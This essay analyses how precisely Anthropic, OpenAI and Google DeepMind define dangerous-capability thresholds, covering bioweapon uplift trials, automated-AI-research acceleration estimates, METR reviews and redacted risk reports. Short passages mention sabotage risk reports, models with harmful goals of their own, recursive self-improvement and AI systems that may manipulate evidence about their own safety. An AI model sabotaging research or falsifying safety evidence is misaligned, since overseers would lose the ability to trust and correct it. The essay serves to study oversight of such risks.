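Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat showing that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. A developer sets a maximum tolerable success rate, runs trials and checks whether the results show that the true rate is lower. When they applied this test to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power to support the accompanying safety claims. They also describe a sequential method, in which testers check the results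 as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. When the capability is absent, this method needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average.

Testing for several abilities requires more trials of each, because every test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by mistake. A simple correction divides the permitted error among the tests. With five abilities and a total error of 5 percent, each test is allowed 1 percent, and the upper bound on the success rate after *n* straight failures rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.6/*n*. The developer would then need roughly 460 straight failures for each ability, up from 300, to rule out a 1 percent success rate.

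The 3/*n* bound applies to the model as the testers prompted and equipped it, so more trials cannot compensate for poor elicitation. If an attacker finds a better method, the success rate may be far higher than 3/*n*.

### What the biology threshold asked

The threshold for biological weapons was never as exact as the one for replication. In version 1.0, Anthropic set it at the point where access to a model would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from this baseline so that a competitor's dangerous model could not make its own look harmless. It promised to identify the likely threats, the relevant abilities and the tests for them, but warned that people disagreed about each step.

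Version 2.0 used wording that largely survives today, referring to models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. An appendix specified that testers should compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The attackers would have funding and up to a year, but no initial specialised expertise. Anthropic admitted that the comparison was hard to make in practice and that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of the abilities that would lead it to act and planned to share the list with government institutes.

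Even the parts that look precise are open to dispute. The threshold in the main text covers helping people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while the version in the appendix covers helping them obtain, produce *or* deploy them. A model that helps with only one stage could meet the appendix's definition but not the main text's.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold, CBRN-4 (short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The original threshold became CBRN-3. In version 2.2, Anthropic defined CBRN-4 as the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

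### Safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that its next models might. It reserved the right to remove them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold for them. The longer report published with the model, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the preparations as a response to the rising chance that future models would meet the threshold.

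Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy was meant to require stronger safeguards when tests failed to show that a model was safe enough, even if they did not show that it was dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and examines whether the company's tests supported its decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards.

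A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that a company treats as if it had. Users see no difference, because the safeguards are the same. But when a company declares that its model has reached ASL-3, later evidence can contradict the claim. A company that activates the safeguards as a precaution has said only that it is unsure, so nobody can check whether its threshold was in the right place.

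Precautionary activation still avoided a possible miss when better evidence might have taken months to collect, and that mattered most for safety. It was possible only because Anthropic had prepared the safeguards early.

Anthropic made one change to the required safeguards that same month. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. The change settled the question on which Anthropic's staff had disagreed, but it also narrowed the commitment in the month the commitment first applied, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic was correcting the text or avoiding a requirement.

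### Tests with two cut-offs

Anthropic's tests from this period show how wide the grey zone was. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report on the model's abilities and risks published with its release) distinguishes tests for ruling an ability out, where only a low score is informative, from harder tests for ruling it in. Even a high score on a rule-in test is not conclusive, because the two executives base their decision on the evidence as a whole.

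On one set of two long virology tasks, a score below 50 percent ruled out the ASL-3 ability, a score above 80 percent counted towards ruling it in, and anything between meant further study was needed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 85 and 91 percent on the two tasks. It scored 48 percent on a separate set of virology questions, where experts averaged 22 percent. Anthropic concluded that ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate.

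Anthropic had less to base the higher threshold on. On questions about creative biology, a small group of people with doctorates scored 14 percent and the model scored 52 percent, but Anthropic did not know what a passing score should be.

### An uplift trial just short of double

An uplift trial avoids part of this problem by measuring people's performance with and without the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for Anthropic and none for the six other companies it covers. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

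Anthropic ran a separate series of trials for the CBRN-4 threshold. Experts with doctoral-level training wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders scored it and counted critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol unworkable. Anthropic registered in advance two results that would each be an important sign of growing ability: an average score more than twice the control group's, and fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

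| Model | Average score with the model | Score relative to the control group | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32× | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82× | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97× | 5.8 |

Claude Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the 2× mark. Dividing 0.668 by 1.97 gives a control group average of about 0.339. If that average had been 0.334, about half a point lower on a 100-point scale, the ratio would have been exactly 2.

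The system card's account of the trial gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals for these results. Suppose each group had ten people, as in the largest groups of the acquisition trial, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. The 95 percent confidence interval for a ratio of 1.97 would then run from about 1.45 to 2.7. With 100 people in each group, it would still run from about 1.8 to 2.2. In both cases, the true ratio could be above or below the mark.

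An exact definition could have dealt with this by stating how to treat uncertainty. Both imaginary trials would have met the threshold if it were "the upper end of the interval exceeds 2", and neither would have if it were "the lower end exceeds 2". Anthropic's threshold used only the average, so the result could depend on which experts happened to be in the control group.

Participants also had more time in the later trial, with four days for Opus 4.5 compared with two for Opus 4. Anthropic rightly compared each group with its own control group, but the extra time may have helped people with and without the model by different amounts. Doubling the control group's score also becomes harder as that score rises. If the scale ends at 1, as the reported scores suggest, no model could double a control group's average score if it was above 0.5.

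Anthropic measures risk against the tools available in 2023, but the control group in a 2025 trial uses the internet of 2025. If that internet is more helpful, the trial will understate the model's uplift over the policy's 2023 baseline.

Anthropic judged that its models were "significantly far away" from CBRN-4 in the same document that reported the 1.97× result. The two statements are compatible, since the company considered the marks highly conservative and had other evidence, including reviews by outside experts who found some increase in risk. It also warned that writing a good protocol may have little to do with carrying it out, and that it might change the marks as it learned more. The 2× figure was therefore exact but had no fixed consequence. Readers knew which result to check and could see how close the model had come, but Anthropic would still have had to decide what a result of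 2.1× meant.

Laboratory trials test whether people can carry out a protocol, which is different from being able to write one. Anthropic was unsure how much practical skill matters compared with knowledge, so it funded longer studies to find out. Such trials are closer to the real danger than any written test. But like the one Anthropic supported, which had ambiguous results, they can be too slow for a company deciding whether it may release its next model.

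### When a loose threshold turned out to be wrong

Version 3.0 divided the biology threshold into one for known types of weapon and one for novel types. The threshold for novel types covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert teams with moderate resources, to produce weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic conceded in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that this wording, taken "at face value", already applied to many models. Anthropic still determined that Opus 4.7 did not pass the threshold. It argued that a very literal reading did not match the risks the policy was about, and it expected to revise the text.

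It did so on 26 May. Under the current text, a model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to complete an entire project that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic suggests that there are hundreds of such specialists, that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the baseline is the best AI of 2023. The harm must now be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which is a lower bar than before, but the model must be much more capable.

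This episode complicates the claim that nobody can show a vague definition to be wrong. "Significantly help" has no upper limit, but once models became useful enough to experts, Anthropic could no longer plausibly deny that they met it. The problem was instead that the vague wording let the company decide that the threshold did not apply because it was not meant literally. An exact threshold would have forced Anthropic either to declare that the model had crossed it or to change the text before releasing the model.

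The new wording is more informative, though still some way from exact. Outsiders would need to agree on who counts as a world-leading specialist and what such a person contributes. They would also need a way to test the claim without letting anyone attempt the project.

Anthropic was also unsure about the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. In the Opus 4.7 system card, it wrote that it was hard to be sure whether a model passed it. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biology that every company could use, but found the evidence insufficient. Their model multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage of an attack. Several of those probabilities are missing because most existing tests measure knowledge, and there are no agreed tests for the practical stages.

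This approach also reveals an ambiguity in "significantly". Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of completing one stage and, after that, a 0.5 percent chance of completing all the others. The overall chance is 0.1 percent. If a model triples the chance at that one stage, the overall chance rises to 0.3 percent. One assessor could call this a tripling of the risk of a catastrophe, and another could call it a rise of 0.2 percentage points. The policy does not specify which comparison to use.

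Anthropic still used precautionary language when it assessed Claude Opus 5. It treats the model as having the ability described in the threshold for known weapons, but not the one for novel weapons, and applies the same ASL-3 protections it applied to Claude Opus 4.8.

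## What happened when Anthropic tried to define automated AI research?

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research four times between October 2024 and July 2026. This capability should have been easier to define than help with weapons, because Anthropic can observe AI research in its own offices, without volunteers or a harmless substitute for a dangerous task. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the latest version of the threshold. In a document dated one day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet that version.

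An AI system that does much of the work of AI research could help build a better successor, which could then help build the next one even sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The fear behind the threshold is that, if this happened, the other dangers in Anthropic's policy could develop quickly, before anyone had the safeguards ready.

### From a junior researcher's job to a rate of progress

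Anthropic added the threshold in version 2.0, in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it covered AI systems that can "significantly advance AI development". It combined the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher with the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which is the growth in computing power multiplied by the growth in how efficiently developers use it.

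These abilities may arrive at very different times. A company could hand its most junior jobs to a model and still progress at about the same pace if it was short of computing power or good ideas. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic split them into separate thresholds and gave more detail on the safeguards for each. The lower threshold, for entry-level work, was called AI R&D-4 (short for research and development). Anthropic also withdrew a promise to write the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, because it had found that capability thresholds do not come in neat levels.

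AI R&D-4 is hard to test for, although it looks concrete because most people can picture a junior researcher's job. A computer can check whether a model has made a program run faster, but a junior researcher also has to notice when an experiment has gone wrong, ask the right colleague about it and decide what to try next.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had given similar warnings in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

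In its Risk Report, published later that month, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe through automated research as very low for Opus 4.6 and its weaker models. Part of its evidence was the staff survey that METR (2026) criticised. People who use a model every day know a lot about where it fails, but a survey records what they believe it could do with a whole job rather than how it performs when given one.

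Anthropic had prepared for this uncertainty. If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the company would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier trial of the format on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in which Anthropic argued that their sabotage risk was very low but not negligible.

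Anthropic published its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR, which saw an unredacted copy, found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in some places.

This was another precautionary activation, and it took little effort because the safeguard was a document. It also replaced the question of whether a model could do a junior researcher's job with the easier question of whether one model is clearly better than another. The first takes a good deal of imagination to judge, while the second can usually be answered by giving both models the same tests.

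Two weeks after publishing the report, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold in version 3.0. The report was the main thing that crossing the threshold would have required, and version 3.0 made such reports a regular requirement. The change was therefore less of a way to avoid the commitment than it looks, coming so soon after Anthropic admitted that the threshold was hard to rule out. The main loss to the public was that Anthropic no longer had to state whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

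### Doubled progress is not doubled productivity

Version 3.0 kept the idea of a dramatic acceleration, describing AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of the people who improve them. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate at which models improve.

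The two readings differ greatly. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubled progress makes that gain 81-fold, or about 44 percent growth a month instead of 20 percent. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

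Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve this. (She is on METR's staff but was writing in a personal capacity.) Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the pace of efficiency gains rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that pace therefore takes nine times as much labour. Applying her assumption to Anthropic's example gives these figures:

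| How much faster researchers work | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly gain overall | Rate of progress relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1× |
| 2× | 4.7-fold | 14-fold | 1.21× |
| 4× | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5× |
| 9× | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2× |
| 12× | 45-fold | 135-fold | 2.23× |

Doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only about a fifth. A company could therefore have met version 3.0's threshold if "progress" was read as productivity, while falling well short if it was read literally. This ambiguity could have mattered because people had reported a fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic from its model Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that Mythos helped staff as much as doing everything four times faster would, including meetings and thinking. But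 anyone who accepted the fourfold figure and the productivity reading would have had to conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

The table's last row comes from informal Slack polls in October 2026, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may be around tenfold by now, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. By the staff's estimate, Anthropic would then be just past the threshold. But this depends heavily on the square root. If labour counted for only a third of the result, working 12 times faster would raise the rate of progress to about 1.64 times the baseline.

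Under version 3.1, a model would also meet the threshold if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This test is easier to understand than a rate of progress, but it would probably be met late, because Cotra's figures have progress doubling while every human researcher is still employed.

### A comparison with a world without AI

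Version 3.1 compared the rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions", which nobody can observe once AI is contributing. Its doubling test could also be met without any visible change in the trend. For example, if improvements were becoming harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed to half its old pace. AI that restored the old pace would then have doubled progress relative to that baseline.

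Anthropic decided that such a case should not count, because the trend might continue without speeding up. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, progress must be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate that Anthropic had observed, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much. Anthropic also changed the forecast attached to the test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) required only that continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", while version 3.4 requires that this "seems likely". Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

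Each of these changes made the threshold harder to meet, and Anthropic made them a week before the cut-off date for its next Risk Report, in which it would have to assess whether it had met the threshold. The timing alone justifies suspicion. In Anthropic's favour, it published the case that prompted the change, so readers can judge whether a steady trend should count as a dramatic acceleration. The revision also delayed the threshold only briefly.

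The new wording is an improvement because its historical comparison uses a measurable rate, but someone still has to decide what counts as a model generation when a company releases several models a year. They also have to decide when AI's contribution first became "significant", because that determines which earlier years belong in the comparison.

### Just under two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before. One reason, noted in the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that Anthropic's models had reached the top of the company's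 best tests based on set tasks.

Once it had exhausted those tests, Anthropic had to rely on signs of faster research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less definite in the version it kept private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was slightly below two and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. (By coincidence, Claude Opus 4.5 had the same ratio in the virology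 trial, which measured something unrelated.)

In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 means a yearly gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. No one would expect the danger to differ much between the two. "Less than a factor of 2" is as true of 1.2 as it is of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A numerical threshold encourages a company to report which side of the number it is on. The number also helped METR show what was wrong with the public wording, because METR could compare one figure with another.

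METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR calls this an early warning threshold, which helps explain how a company could cross it while the risk stayed low.

### How fast was Anthropic moving?

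METR's review was part of a larger investigation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal records at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

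Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Most of the figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Two others come from Anthropic's system cards of the time, via Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

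| Estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before Mowshowitz's post | At least 1.5× |
| A system card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7× |
| METR's main analysis of the index, including newer internal models | 1.9× (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| The same index with every developer's models included | 1.4× |
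| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

Every range in the table includes a doubling, so the evidence can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. The policy doesn't specify whether the best estimate has to reach two or whether the range only has to include it. A company that preferred a false alarm to a miss could count the threshold as met once the upper end of the range passed two, and METR's main analysis would easily have met that test.

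The choice of models matters as much as the statistics. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may mean that analysts had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could also make the increase look larger than it was. Version 3.4 guards against this by using the fastest extended rate as its baseline, but METR's published figure uses the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not have been Anthropic's fastest.

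METR also estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026, perhaps about 80 percent. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

That 80 percent easily satisfies the part of the threshold about causes, which requires only that it be "plausible" that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling. But it also means that progress can double compared with the past without doubling compared with what Anthropic would expect without AI. If the earlier rate was 1, the current rate is 2, and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI would now be 1.2. The current rate is only about 1.67 times that. With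 AI's share still at 80 percent, the current rate would have to be about 2.67 for progress to have at least doubled on both comparisons.

Cotra compared the same threshold with METR's public findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. She had not seen the unredacted evidence, and she summarised the doubling test as a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Her conclusion is reasonable under that comparison. The arithmetic for the other comparison assumes that the contributions of AI and everything else can be added together, which is also debatable. A reader who knows the policy well could defend either answer, so the threshold is not exact even though it is stated as a number.

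### Three filings in sixteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". In the second, on 2 November, it added that this had already happened. It also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, but said it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold.

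In the third version, on 10 November, Anthropic removed the statement about current models and announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on how its current ones had performed. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's whole research staff.

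Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Version 3.4 allows for this because Anthropic can meet the threshold if it will "observe or expect" a doubling, even before the doubling shows up in its results.

The word "expect" makes sense because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when the company was building the models it has now tested. If it takes six months of results to confirm that the pace of progress has doubled, the company will already have made a normal year's progress by then. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators", and it had already missed one acceleration while it was happening. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, similarly argues that researchers in any science can see at once that they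 are more productive, but people can recognise true progress only in retrospect.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation. They could at least dispute the figure of 1.97, because METR had recalculated it from Anthropic's data. For the November determination, Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It had also stopped METR from publishing some material, including forecasts of how future models would perform. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

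Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder in charge of carrying out the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

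This kind of secrecy may be unavoidable for this threshold, because competitors could use the best evidence that a company has sped up its AI research to speed up their own. By contrast, a developer can publish the results of a biology trial, except for details that would help an attacker, without helping its competitors much.

An expectation is also hard to refute later. If progress at Anthropic has not doubled by the end of 2027, the company could say that the models it was thinking of were late or that safety measures had slowed them down. Anthropic could have made its determination checkable by publishing one forecast with it, such as the index score it expected a year later.

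In the setting of this announcement, commercial pressure can produce false alarms as well as misses. A company facing a pause has a reason to deny that it has crossed a threshold. A company selling shares also has reasons to say that it has crossed one, because it may face lawsuits if it hides a serious risk, and "our research is going twice as fast" is good news for investors. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, observed after the second filing that the disclosures supported Anthropic's claim to a technical advantage while warning of safety constraints that could slow its business. Nothing shows that commercial pressure influenced the determination, but it is more likely to produce a false alarm when the alarm would do the company little harm.

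### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its policy lists several plans for this stage, two of which were already goals in its public roadmap: the "moonshot" projects meant to protect its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers, and the central records of AI development. Anthropic will also examine Claude's behaviour systematically, and its testers must become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws.

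Most of these plans describe long projects, so a developer that starts them on the day it meets the threshold will not have them ready for some time. Early notice therefore matters, and the word "expect" helps to provide it.

Anthropic recommends much stricter standards for the whole industry at the same threshold. It says a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. The developer should also assume that its AI systems may have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards on its own, and only its two promises about competitors would require it to delay its work.

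The clearest procedural consequence is outside review, but the distinction between a model and a rate of progress makes it unclear whether that review is required. Anthropic must get one only if a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model that it concludes has crossed the threshold. In November, it had concluded that the company had met the threshold, but not that Mythos 5.2 had. Read literally, the requirement might not apply to any model Anthropic had released. Anthropic's separate list of plans includes outside review of its Risk Reports at this stage, but one definition for both purposes would have removed the doubt. The next Risk Report is due by the middle of February 2027, six months after the last one.

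Anthropic wrote in its third filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the August Risk Report was still the latest entry. Investors therefore learned of the determination from a legal document before Anthropic told the policy's ordinary readers. Version 3.4 was still the current policy.

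Reports of the determination reached a wider public just as the share sale began. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish article based on a Financial Times report, says Anthropic has activated part of its safety policy. It also reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, and its chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company of racing towards AI that can build itself. The day before the sale on 19 November, the Center for AI Safety released a public statement highlighting the risks Anthropic was taking. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed the statement by 24 November.

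These critics object to the race itself, so a better definition would not satisfy them. With the threshold, they could point to a date and an admission, which vaguer warnings about faster research would not have provided. But Anthropic had promised so little at that point that they could not accuse it of breaking a promise. Mowshowitz had criticised version 3.0 for its vague language but was more positive about the reports it introduced. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that he had been wrong to doubt them, since Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

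Other measures might suit an earlier trigger better than the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide up their computing power. A company can measure these things as they happen, without estimating what progress would have been like without AI. Narayanan warns against reading too much into the share of research AI performs, because handing tasks to AI doesn't necessarily speed up research as a whole. People still have to do the hard-to-specify work between the tasks.

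He thinks that human bottleneck is essential for staying in control. He wants regulators to focus on the point at which it disappears and AI development becomes a closed loop, which he considers a more practical target than a limit on computing power or a threshold based on harm. Anthropic expressed a similar idea in its filing of 2 November. According to the DoNews article, it told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering updating its policy to preserve human control.

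## How have the definitions of OpenAI and Google DeepMind held up?

Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at double the normal rate of progress. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which replaced the December 2023 original on 15 April 2025, set OpenAI's highest threshold for the same ability at five times the 2024 pace.

### Two thresholds for each ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities and gives each a High and a Critical threshold. A High model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it specifies safeguards good enough for that level.

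| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021, for people with basic technical training to create known threats | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
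| AI self-improvement | The same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |

The 2023 version also had two lower levels, and OpenAI had promised to release nothing above "medium" risk, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Under version 2, OpenAI may release a model rated High once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

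Version 2 also covers fewer dangers. OpenAI now tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria, including that tests can measure it. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings. It added autonomous replication and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, to the same list. It removed persuasion from the framework because it thought persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that reasoning unconvincing. The old Critical threshold had described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interests.

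Leaving out a danger because nobody can measure it yet can cause a miss just as a badly placed line can.

### A generation in four weeks

OpenAI's example of its Critical research threshold is progress equal to the step from its model o1 to its model o3, made in four weeks. This implies that the same step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The example is fairly concrete because it names two models whose scores researchers can compare.

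The threshold is very high. In Anthropic's illustration, a fivefold rate of progress would mean yearly growth of about 59,000-fold (9 to the fifth power), compared with 81-fold for a doubling. On Cotra's assumption, researchers would have to work 81 times faster instead of nine times faster. A company moving at the speed METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026 would be far below the threshold.

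The pace must also last for several months. At that speed, a company would produce about three generations in three months, which would have taken well over a year in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the "superhuman research-scientist agent", which could be met much earlier. But people can argue indefinitely about whether an agent is a superhuman scientist, so the critic who called the threshold "hardly falsifiable" was right about the leading indicator.

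### Google's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Its researchers also run early-warning tests with lower alert thresholds. Announcing version 3, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened its definitions to single out the threats that need the strictest measures, and that it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

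In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google did not declare that either model had reached the critical level. Such an alert is useful because a company can act on it before deciding whether the model is dangerous, but the company must still use its own judgment to make that harder decision.

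Google's definition of the critical level for cyberattacks is less exact than OpenAI's definition of High. A model reaches Google's level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues classify this threshold as based on outcomes, while OpenAI's is based on what the model can do. They point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Google's.

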